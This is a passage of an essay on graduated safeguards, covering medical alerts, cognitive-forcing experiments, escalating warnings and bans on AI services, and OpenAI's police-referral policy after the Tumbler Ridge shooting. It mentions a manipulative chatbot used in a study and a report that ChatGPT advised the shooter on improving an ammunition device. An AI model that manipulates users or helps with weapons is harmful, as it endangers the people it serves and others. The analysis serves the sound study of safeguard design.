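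If the near-hard-stop group had responded like the control group, about 26 of its alerts would have had the desired response instead of 111. The stronger alert therefore changed about 85 orders and delayed treatment for four patients, or one for every 21 changed orders. Whether the delays were justified depends on how much harm the 85 combinations would have done, which these figures don't show. Some of the combinations may have been appropriate. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

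The ten-minute measure is also flawed because it counts a doctor who gives up on a necessary drug as a success. An AI operator would make the same mistake if it judged a block by how few users tried again.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, is more encouraging about alerts in general. Almost all the studies reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' health reported that it improved. Besides Strom's trial, the review points to one other worrying result, a rise in surgical-site infections after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

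### Making people think before they see the advice

An alert prompts someone to reconsider a decision they have already made. Another approach is to make them think before they decide, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. Medical examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried this with advice from a simulated AI. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice immediately, with an explanation. Others had to wait 30 seconds, give their own answer first, or click a button to see the advice. These three forcing designs did about equally well, so the table combines them.

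| Participants who chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, forcing reduced the share of people who followed that choice from 64% to 48%. The share who followed the AI's complete decision, including its choice of replacement, fell from 30% to 26%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Even with forcing, people did much worse on these questions than those who had no AI.

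Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. People who thought for themselves rejected some correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

The break-even rule for interrupting agents also applies here. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the advice was right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time (5/24). Most everyday AI advice is probably wrong less often than that. But if following bad advice is ten times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the threshold falls to about 2.6%. These estimates are rough because the 5-point loss comes from small differences between rounded averages.

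Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simpler ones, at 2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale. The forcing designs mostly helped people who enjoy mental effort. These people followed wrong advice 57% of the time, down from 77% with the simpler designs, although they liked and trusted the forcing designs less. Among everyone else, the drop from 50% to 37% was not statistically significant.

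A pause can also come after the advice. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, studied anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. They had 47 people predict whether students would pass a class while they could see an AI's prediction. Participants had to spend 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds on each student. For some students, the researchers had secretly reversed a correct AI prediction. People disagreed with these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

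This suggests giving people more time when the AI is less confident. Rastogi and colleagues tested that policy on 479 people and found that extra time alone did not significantly improve their decisions. When the AI was unsure and wrong, people who had 25 seconds were right in 37.5% of cases, compared with 43.8% for people who also saw that the AI's confidence was low. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including people who worked without the AI. No group saw the confidence label without the extra time, so the label alone may have produced the improvement.

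### The same idea with language models

Newer experiments on cognitive forcing have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists it among measures that help people rely on AI appropriately, but several studies with language models found no clear benefit.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see a customised GPT-4's diagnosis before or after giving their own. Doctors who answered first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Doctors who answered first took about a minute longer per case, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

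Committing to an answer first is supposed to protect people from an AI's mistakes, but this AI scored higher than doctors without AI help, so the doctors needed less protection. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but it received the doctor's answer along with the case, and Everett and colleagues saw signs that the answer influenced its analysis. An operator that wants two independent opinions should keep each one hidden until both are complete.

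*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on AI plans like the ones coding agents ask users to approve. The 214 participants reviewed five plans for writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and others had to say what would happen if an important step failed or changed.

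People who answered the assumptions question accepted fewer flawed plans than those who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from people who only clicked "Proceed". An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants linked the assumptions question to less accurate feedback than no question. These results only weakly support adding compulsory questions to an agent's plan. Users' opinions wouldn't settle whether such questions help, since participants rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering the assumptions question alone, although answering both did not make them more accurate.

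A light interruption did better in *AI Watchdog* (2026), in which 150 people made choices while talking with a manipulative chatbot. Without help, they followed its recommendations 71.7% of the time. A dismissible warning at the relevant moment reduced this to 53.7%. For example, the share who chose a worse and more expensive hotel fell from 50% to 13%.

When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which was not significantly different from the rate with no warning or with the simpler warning. The experiment therefore gives no reason to require a reply, but it doesn't show that requiring one does harm. With about 30 people in each group, it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

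Doctors often dismiss their alerts, but a dismissable warning worked here, possibly because participants saw only a few warnings in a short session. Nobody knows whether the effect would last over months of daily use.

A delay without any task or explanation can make users rate an AI's answers more highly. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each answer from a language model. The wait didn't change how they used the model, but people who waited 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer. Many took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating. A safeguard that holds an answer for several seconds could therefore make users trust the answer more, even if the safeguard only checked for forbidden content. Telling users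 the real reason for the wait might prevent this.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) also found that making people pause over the AI's advice improved their decisions when they trusted it a lot, but a ten-second "AI is thinking" message didn't help people who trusted it too little. This supports using pauses selectively, although an operator would need a way to estimate a user's trust without constantly asking.

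### Time to think and time without treatment

The pauses in these experiments took some of the participants' time but harmed nobody else. In Strom's trial, the delay harmed patients, and a single patient could go without a necessary drug for three days. By comparison, a 25-second pause on all 342 alerts would have taken less than two and a half hours of clinicians' time over six months.

A phone call to a pharmacist takes minutes, so most of a three-day delay can't have been spent thinking. More probably, the order stopped and nobody made sure it restarted. Penn Medicine says that at the two hospitals after the trial, an order for both drugs instead prompts a pharmacist to call about changing the prescription. The pharmacist then has a reason to follow up even if the prescriber is busy with someone else.

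AI operators can copy this arrangement. If a safeguard holds an agent's payment, a named reviewer should contact the user and decide before the payment is due. The system should also show the reviewer when the action will stop being useful. A weekend hold does little harm to a routine software update, but a company could lose its web address if the agent was renewing the registration on the last day.

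When a task has a deadline, time set aside for thinking leaves less time for the rest of the work. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents and asked them to write a reasoned decision. With 30 minutes available, people who began without a language model wrote better essays than those who had one from the start. With only 10 minutes, those who had the model from the start did better. A compulsory period of independent thought may therefore suit a planned database migration better than an outage that is already affecting customers.

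### From hospitals to AI systems

Frequent false alarms probably affect users of AI systems as they affect doctors, because the effect depends on habit rather than medical training. Doctors often override alerts, and users of coding agents seem to develop approval fatigue too. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, suggests that understanding overrides better could help hospitals decide which hard alerts to soften and which alerts to turn off. Operators of AI systems could review their approval prompts in the same way.

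However, a doctor who overrides an alert usually knows the patient and can watch for bleeding. A member of the public who dismisses a warning about an AI's medical advice may have no plan to watch for harm, so an operator has less reason to assume that the override was sensible. The near-hard stop also relied on a pharmacist who could judge the case over the phone. An operator that offers only an appeal form that nobody reads for a week has in practice imposed a hard stop.

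Hospitals can also learn what happened to their patients. Strom's team found the four delays because it monitored patients as well as prescriptions. A silent trial, in which the alert's decisions are recorded but not shown to doctors, could not have revealed the delays because no doctor would have had to stop. An AI operator rarely learns what a user did after a block, but it could ask a sample of blocked users a few days later whether they still needed the answer and what problems the wait had caused.

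## Escalating in steps from a warning to a ban

The operator of an AI service often deals with the same user for months, so it can start with a mild response and move to a stronger one if the first fails or the evidence grows. A hospital alert, by contrast, responds to a single prescription, regardless of what the doctor did about the last alert.

### Why start with a warning

The best-known argument for escalation concerns the regulation of business. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) recommend that agencies use tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory that they call "provokable but forgiving", rather than rely on punishment or persuasion alone. The agency begins with a soft response, keeps to it while the firm shows willingness to comply, and gets tougher if the firm doesn't (Gezelius, 2019, *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*).

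Ayres and Braithwaite arrange the possible responses in a pyramid. The mild ones form the wide base because the agency uses them most often, and the severe ones are at the top. A firm has more reason to act on a polite letter from an agency that could shut it down, so Ayres and Braithwaite expect agencies with severe powers to need them less. In *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007), Valerie Braithwaite adds that the agency should explain its disapproval fully, listen to objections and move back down once people cooperate.

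Escalation also produces evidence, because people respond to warnings differently. Suppose a service warns 1,000 users, of whom 100 are misusers. If half of the misusers and a tenth of the others repeat the violation, 50 misusers and 90 others remain, so the share of misusers has risen from 10% to 36%. A second warning with the same effect would leave 25 misusers and 9 others, raising the share to 74%. In the earlier calculation, a ban was worthwhile only above 33%, so it would be worthwhile for users who ignored two warnings but not for everyone at the first violation. In practice the second warning will probably separate the groups less well, because a harmless user who continued after the first may have a good reason, such as writing a crime novel.

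### Three conditions that AI services may not meet

John Braithwaite's page *Responsive regulation* includes nursing homes among its examples. A nursing home is easy to regulate in steps because the inspector will return, the home can't quickly change its identity, and residents can usually survive the first minor breach. Users of AI services are harder to regulate this way because they may not return, can change identity more easily, and may cause serious harm with their first breach.

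Regular users come back often, but someone who wants a single dangerous answer may never return. An account may also carry messages from many people. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes a sudden suspension and suspects it was caused by a moderation bot they had built, which used their account to check other people's chats. Nobody has confirmed the story, but it shows how escalating penalties meant for one person could punish them for what others wrote.

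A ban is hardly a threat if the user can open a new account in ten minutes and start again at the first step. It does the most harm to people who have years of work in an account, which gives them a reason to heed a warning but also makes a wrongful ban worse. OpenAI looks for banned users who open new accounts, according to LLMBase.

Linking accounts makes bans harder to escape but also produces false positives. Suppose a million people open accounts and 1,000 of them are banned users coming back. A system that recognises 90% of those users and wrongly links 1 in 10,000 of the rest would make 900 correct links and about 100 wrong ones. 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a ChatGPT subscriber who complained in November 2026 of losing an account over a supposed link to another that OpenAI had closed earlier. The user denied having any other account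 and said that OpenAI rejected the appeal within about an hour.

The third condition does not hold if one success can cause a disaster, as with the hazards that an operator should block every time. But operators can decide how to treat the person separately from whether to answer. They can refuse every request for help with a pathogen and still respond mildly to a person's first request, because a refused request has done no harm yet. Each further attempt gives that person another chance to find a gap in the filter, so there should be few steps between a warning and a ban for such requests.

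A ladder also depends on detection. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) ask what theories such as the pyramid can offer a regulator that struggles to adjust its inspections. An AI operator whose filter misses most misuse has the same problem, because undetected misusers never receive a warning.

### Asking people to reconsider

There is good evidence on one very mild step, a prompt to reconsider a message before posting it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week randomised trial with 219,052 Twitter users who had tried to post a reply in English that a filter flagged as offensive. Twitter asked one group whether they wanted to review the reply, and they could then edit it, delete it or post it unchanged. The other group saw no prompt. The filter was fairly accurate, since human annotators agreed that 95% of a sample of flagged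 replies were toxic.

Users posted 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of 100 revisions, 23 made no real change, 18 disguised a swear word with asterisks or something similar, and 3 made the reply more offensive. Annotators judged about a third of the revised replies inoffensive. Counting these and the cancelled replies, about 16% of prompts stopped an offensive reply.

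Over the six weeks, prompted users sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 sent by other users. The total number of replies didn't fall, so the prompts don't seem to have put people off talking. The overall effect is smaller than 16% because users received only about two prompts each, perhaps partly because Twitter showed each user at most two a day. Cancelled and revised replies account for roughly three-quarters of the reduction, and the rest came from people writing fewer offensive replies in the first place. The prompted group also had 12.9% fewer users who wrote at least five flagged replies.

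At the first prompt, people who often wrote offensive replies cancelled about the same share of them (11%) as people who wrote only one. But users became less likely to cancel or revise with each further prompt, which is a reason to move to a stronger measure after a warning or two. Twitter paid for the study and employed all three researchers, but the trial's size and random assignment make the main result fairly convincing.

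Evidence on what to do after a violation is weaker. Katsaros and colleagues cite a study of Reddit in which users who received an explanation for a post's removal were less likely to have later posts removed. In another study they cite, teaching users the rules in the week after a removal had a similar effect. Both studies support explaining a strike (a recorded violation that counts towards a stronger response), but neither shows whether a week's suspension works better than a day's.

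### Interrupting and pointing to help

A warning can also work for far more serious behaviour. From March 2022, a chatbot called reThink appeared on Pornhub's British site when someone searched for sexual material involving children. It directed them to Stop It Now, a support service run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. Searches of this kind fell during the trial, and in 82% of sessions the user stopped after a single warning, according to NWG Network. That share includes people who would have stopped anyway, and some users may have gone to another site.

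*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) counts only 1,656 requests for information or support from 2.8 million appearances of the chatbot, or about one in 1,700. But the chatbot rarely interrupted users who had searched for something else, because 99% of all searches triggered no warning, according to WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos*.

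In November 2026 OpenAI announced a similar step for ChatGPT, developed with advice from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation and Joel Scanlan, who led the reThink evaluation. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes "interventions that interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help". If someone tries to find abusive material, a warning explains the consequences and where to get support. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

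Even for such a serious matter, an immediate permanent ban adds little protection if ChatGPT has refused to provide the material, and it removes a chance to reach someone who might accept help. The day-long pause gives the person time away from the service and is too short to make opening a new account worthwhile. It is harsher on someone flagged by mistake. A survivor describing their own abuse could lose the conversation and be locked out for a day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond to such disclosures.

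For other violations, OpenAI uses warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, and users can appeal each of these. Its help page doesn't state how long a suspension lasts or when an old warning stops counting. OpenAI has also announced that ChatGPT will end conversations that show a fixation on violence, and that several such endings may trigger a temporary suspension (reported in China by 东方财富网, *OpenAI表示：ChatGPT将自动终止表现出暴力执念的对话*, 2026).

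Escalating in steps only works if people receive the notices. The developer with the moderation bot said the suspension email mentioned an earlier warning, which they had never received. A warning that never arrives still counts as a step towards a ban, even though it can't change the person's behaviour.

### A partial answer or a different model

AI systems can take some mild steps that a social media platform can't, such as answering only part of a request. If someone asks how phishing works, a model can explain the common tricks and how to recognise them without writing a ready-to-send email.

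OpenAI trains its models with a method called safe completion, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The training judges the model's answer, whereas older training taught a model to judge whether a request was acceptable and then answer or refuse. The model loses reward for unsafe content in proportion to its severity, and gains reward for being helpful, either directly or by suggesting a safer alternative. GPT-5 was safer and much more helpful than o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. Its remaining mistakes were also less severe.

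A partial answer can be the best choice when the probability of misuse is too high for a full answer but too low for a refusal. Suppose refusing a harmless user does 1 unit of harm and giving a full answer to someone who misuses it does 100. Suppose also that a partial answer does 0.3 units of harm to the harmless user and 10 units when misused. The partial answer is then best if the probability of misuse is between about 0.3% and 6.5%. Without that option, the operator would have to refuse every request with a probability above about 1%.

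Partial answers work less well when harmless-looking parts add up to a dangerous whole, so the model has to consider what it has already provided. OpenAI describes its models as becoming more cautious as signs of harm emerge in a conversation, which means partial answers can themselves become more restrictive in steps. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a stricter approach, which is to refuse but add an explanation and constructive alternatives. This is safer when even a general answer would help someone do harm.

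The system can also pass the request to a different model, as Anthropic did when Fable 5's filters blocked a biology question and a less capable Claude model answered it. The weaker model may answer a question about a blood test nearly as well, and if a question is dangerous, it can add less to what a misuser could find elsewhere. This works only if the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability. Someone in distress needs a more careful model rather than a less capable one, and OpenAI routes sensitive conversations to safer versions of its models (ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*).

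Both steps are easy to hide, and users object when they are hidden. Many would rather have an open block than a poorer answer that they take for the model's best. Researchers made this kind of complaint about Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development. Most of the objection disappears if the service labels the answer to show which model wrote it or what was left out, and lets the user decline it. A misuser will learn from the label that they have triggered a safeguard, as they would from a block.

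### Delaying a ban on purpose

Some online games wait weeks before banning cheaters and then ban thousands of them at once. An immediate ban would give cheaters, and the people who sell them cheating software, a much better clue about what the game has learned to detect.

Whether banning cheaters in groups reduces cheating depends on how long each cheater would have continued. Suppose a game detects 100 new cheaters a week. If it bans them immediately, the detection method stops working after four weeks. If it bans them in groups every four weeks, the method lasts eight weeks. The table compares how much cheating each policy prevents.

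| How long each cheater would otherwise continue | Immediate bans | Grouped bans |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 weeks | 8,000 weeks of cheating prevented | 14,400 |
| 3 weeks | 1,200 | 900 |

Grouped bans work better against persistent cheaters, although each one gets an average of two extra weeks before being banned. Short-lived cheaters do much of their damage before the ban.

An AI operator could have similar reasons to delay a ban, for instance to find the other accounts in a scam network. But a few weeks of scams may cost people their savings, which is worse than the games spoiled by a few weeks of cheating. The operator should at least keep blocking the harmful answers during the delay, even though this reveals some of what it knows. If blocking can't prevent the harm, it should close the accounts immediately and accept that its detection method may stop working sooner.

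Innocent users benefit from a delay if the operator uses the time to check its evidence. Otherwise they go on storing work in an account that the operator has already decided to close. Some of the ChatGPT users who complained in November said they had received no notice before losing access to their chat history and work files. When the operator acts, it can tell users which rule they broke, roughly when they broke it, and how to appeal, while keeping its detection method secret. The DSA requires hosting services to give reasons when they restrict someone's account. Setting a fixed limit on the delay in advance would also prevent the operator from using an investigation as an excuse to let the harm continue.

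### A worked ladder

The table shows possible escalating steps for an imaginary chat service whose users sometimes ask for scam messages. The service can start with a mild response because the harm comes some time after the answer and a single message rarely does great damage. It would need different rules for hazards that it always blocks, and for threats of violence, where it may have to contact the police.

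| Trigger | Response | Duration | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flag that nobody has confirmed | Refusal or labelled partial answer | One answer | The user can rephrase or report a mistake |
| First strike | Warning that shows the message and the rule | Until the user has read it | A person replies within 7 days |
| Second strike | Pause, with downloads still available | 24 hours | A person replies within 7 days |
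| Third strike | Suspension, after a person has read the messages | 7 days | A second person replies within 2 days |
| Fourth strike | Closure, after two people agree | Permanent, with 30 days to download data | A third person replies within 14 days |

A flag becomes a strike only if a slower second check confirms it. The service gives at most one strike a day, and none until the user has opened the previous notice. Notices appear in the app and by email. One misunderstood conversation therefore can't take anyone from a warning to a ban. Each strike expires after 90 days. A successful appeal immediately deletes the strike and ends any restriction that depended on it. The appeal decision will usually come too late to restore access during a 24-hour pause, but the deleted strike no longer counts toward the next step.

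The second check and the expiry rule greatly reduce the chance of banning a harmless user. Suppose such a user sends 1,000 messages a month and the filter wrongly flags 1 in 2,000, or about six a year. If every flag were a strike and strikes never expired, this user would have an 85% chance of losing the account within a year. If the second check rejected nine out of ten false flags, the chance would fall to about 1 in 300. Adding the 90-day expiry would lower it to about 1 in 4,000.

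These figures hold only if false flags are spread randomly across users. Someone who trains bank staff to recognise fraud would be wrongly flagged far more often, and would go through the same steps again after every successful appeal. A reviewer who accepts such an appeal should therefore record that the user has a legitimate reason for similar requests.

A scammer who makes ten requests a month, eight of which lead to strikes, would lose the account after about 23 days, including eight days of pause and suspension. On average, one request would succeed before then. A scammer who asked only once every 100 days would never get beyond a warning. The service could let strikes last longer, but this would also catch more harmless users. It should skip the lower steps when the evidence is already strong, for example if someone uploads a list of victims and what each has paid.

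The scammer could also open a new account the day the old one closes and get about one more request through before the next closure. The service could respond by limiting how many messages a new account can send in its first month. That would slow the scammer down for a month after each closure, and most honest newcomers would never reach the limit.

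## Signs of violence or self-harm: when to keep talking and when to alert someone

A ban stops a scammer, who needs the service, but someone who is thinking about shooting people or about suicide can act without it. Once the account is closed, the operator can no longer talk to them or notice that they are getting worse. The operator may do better to keep the conversation going, or to alert someone who can reach the person, such as a parent or the police.

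### What OpenAI knew in June 2025

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

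OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account, and staff had reviewed it. The user had reportedly described gun violence in messages over several days, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which it required for a referral. According to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, the people suing OpenAI claim instead that two reviewers considered the user a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia alleges in its own lawsuit that the company's leaders overruled them.

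Some of the evidence that makes the danger look obvious emerged only later. US prosecutors allege that the shooter discussed her preparations with a man in Washington state, in private messages on another service, starting in November 2025. In January she was apparently still deciding between a shopping mall and her old school. If the planning began that late, nobody at OpenAI could have read about it in June. OpenAI did not learn that she had opened a second account until her name became public after the attack.

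The police knew things OpenAI didn't. Officers had visited her home several times about her mental health, most recently in spring 2025, and had once seized guns there. This is the best argument for a call in June. Suppose the odds of an attack were 1 to 1,000 based on the chats alone, and a history like hers is 20 times as common among people who go on to attack as among people who don't. An officer who had both pieces of evidence would put the odds at 1 to 50. An operator that considers only its own evidence will therefore underestimate the value of some referrals.

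British Columbia's lawsuit asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). The claim is plausible but unproven. A relative said that police returned the guns they had seized about a month before the attack, and a report from OpenAI might have changed that decision. A court filing alleges that the shooter used one of the returned guns, but the police said in February that they had never seized the main weapon.

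Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the shooter had made and advised her on improving it. If that is true, the safeguards on ChatGPT's answers also failed, regardless of what the company should have told the police.

### The lawsuits

By November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting. Thirty were filed in early September, after OpenAI walked away from mediation, according to British Columbia's premier, David Eby (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). In the spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. In November, he and OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all the cases, arguing that the law protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games, and that they had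 no duty to warn anyone.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That may be enough in court, but it doesn't settle what a careful company should do. A therapist has met the patient and can ask more questions before deciding. OpenAI had only text, but it had a lot of text and staff whose job was to assess it. Even for therapists, California limits the duty to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims, and it is unclear whether the June messages indicated who might be harmed.

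The public may soon be able to judge for itself, because on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chat logs on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited privacy law and the police investigation as reasons for secrecy. The RCMP had described that investigation as "active and ongoing" in July (Hitchins (2026), in *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation*), but the judge noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. Her order doesn't decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

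### How OpenAI decides whom to report

OpenAI described its procedure in April 2026:

1. Automated tools flag an account or a conversation.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged messages in context, along with any pattern of earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation that leads to a ban, or escalate the case.
3. Investigators assess the overall risk of the escalated cases against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
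4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

OpenAI has loosened its criteria since June 2025. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before the company can treat the risk as imminent. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under the new criteria.

She dated the change to "several months" before her letter, and Global News asked for the exact date but got no answer. If the change came before the shooting, OpenAI already had a record of an account that met its new standard. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Solomon said OpenAI would do so, but the company did not specifically confirm it, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety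 standards following Solomon meeting*. When an operator loosens its criteria, it should review past cases that narrowly missed the old ones, because those people may still be dangerous.

All of this depends on having enough reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages. If an operator lowers its threshold without hiring more people, the most urgent cases may wait longer in the queue.

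### Stricter answers and ended chats

In October 2026, OpenAI announced further steps that don't involve the police. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and will give teenagers less practical information about weapons even if they show no violent intent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). If recent chats contain warning signs, it will also be more careful with information that someone could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

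Stricter answers are a good response to weak evidence, since a harmless user loses only some detail. ChatGPT bases them partly on short safety notes that it carries over from earlier conversations. OpenAI reports that safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 52% improvement could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or from 60% to 91%. The notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some of them probably contain mistakes.

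Ending chats that fixate on violence, as ChatGPT will also do, could interrupt planning and stop the model from encouraging an obsession. But it also ends any attempt to calm the person, and O'Leary's letter had promised more emphasis on de-escalation. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have frightening, unwanted thoughts about hurting others that they have no wish to act on. They may return to the subject repeatedly for reassurance, and a filter could easily misclassify this as a fixation. Before ending a chat, the model should at least tell the person where to get help.

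### What 200 referrals can show

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories.

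One referral was about a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian authorities. They held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life or put a man in jail for something he would never have done. Operators should send both sides of the conversation, because a violent sentence can mean something different if the model suggested it.

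The number of referrals can't show whether the threshold for making them is right. Of 200 referrals, 150 might have concerned real plots, or only two, and in either case any number of attacks could have been missed. Outcomes would help, but they are ambiguous too. If officers visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or there may never have been a plan.

An operator could check its reporting threshold by having independent clinicians assess a random sample of cases just below it. If the clinicians would have reported many of them, the threshold is probably too high. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. It has not committed to publishing referrals by country.

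Reports of child sexual exploitation give some idea of what a broader duty could involve. OpenAI sent 126,597 of them to the American clearing house in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. That is roughly 300 times its quarterly rate of referrals for violence. Software can recognise known abuse images by matching them against a list, but someone has to interpret a threat. If a law produced violence reports on the same scale, the police would receive far weaker evidence.

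### How many people a lower threshold would reach

False alarms are an especially serious problem with mass attacks because such attacks are so rare. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a service has a billion users, 100 of whom will attempt a mass attack this year. An automated filter flags 90 of them and 1 in 10,000 of everyone else, or about 100,000 more people. Reviewers then apply either a strict or a loose standard for telling the police.

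| | Strict standard | Loose standard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Future attackers referred | 72 | 81 |
| Other people referred | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 3.5% | 0.4% |

The loose standard flags nine more attackers but also 18,000 more people who were no danger, or 2,000 for each additional attacker. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often a referral prevents an attack and how much harm a needless referral does.

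If the police can prevent one in four of the attacks they hear about, the strict standard involves about 110 needless referrals for each attack prevented. The loose standard prevents more attacks, but each additional one involves 8,000 needless referrals. If each of those led to a police visit and one visit in 1,000 ended in a death, we would expect eight deaths, as many as the Tumbler Ridge shooter caused. If one visit in 100,000 did, we would expect 0.08 deaths, and the loose standard would look much better. The true figures for referrals from AI companies are unknown, so people can reasonably disagree about the threshold even if they agree on how to weigh the harms.

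A referral to the police can do harm even when nobody dies. Officers may question someone in front of their family, search their home or detain them. Many of the people referred would be ill rather than dangerous, and armed officers can frighten someone who is already confused or paranoid.

Those who want a lower threshold emphasise the people who had no say in the decision. The Logic reported that Eby called OpenAI's changes "cold comfort" to those affected and wants federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged ministers to bring chatbots under Canada's planned online harms law. A common rule would prevent companies from setting their own thresholds by weighing bad publicity against the cost of reviewers.

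Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues against lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police, because doing so would encourage companies to monitor private conversations more closely and could expose users to police investigations "or worse". He also doubts that a duty to report would stop at chatbots, since people write much the same things in emails and stored documents. He would require companies to publish their standards and the number of reports they make. Governments could then set a uniform standard if the companies' own were too strict.

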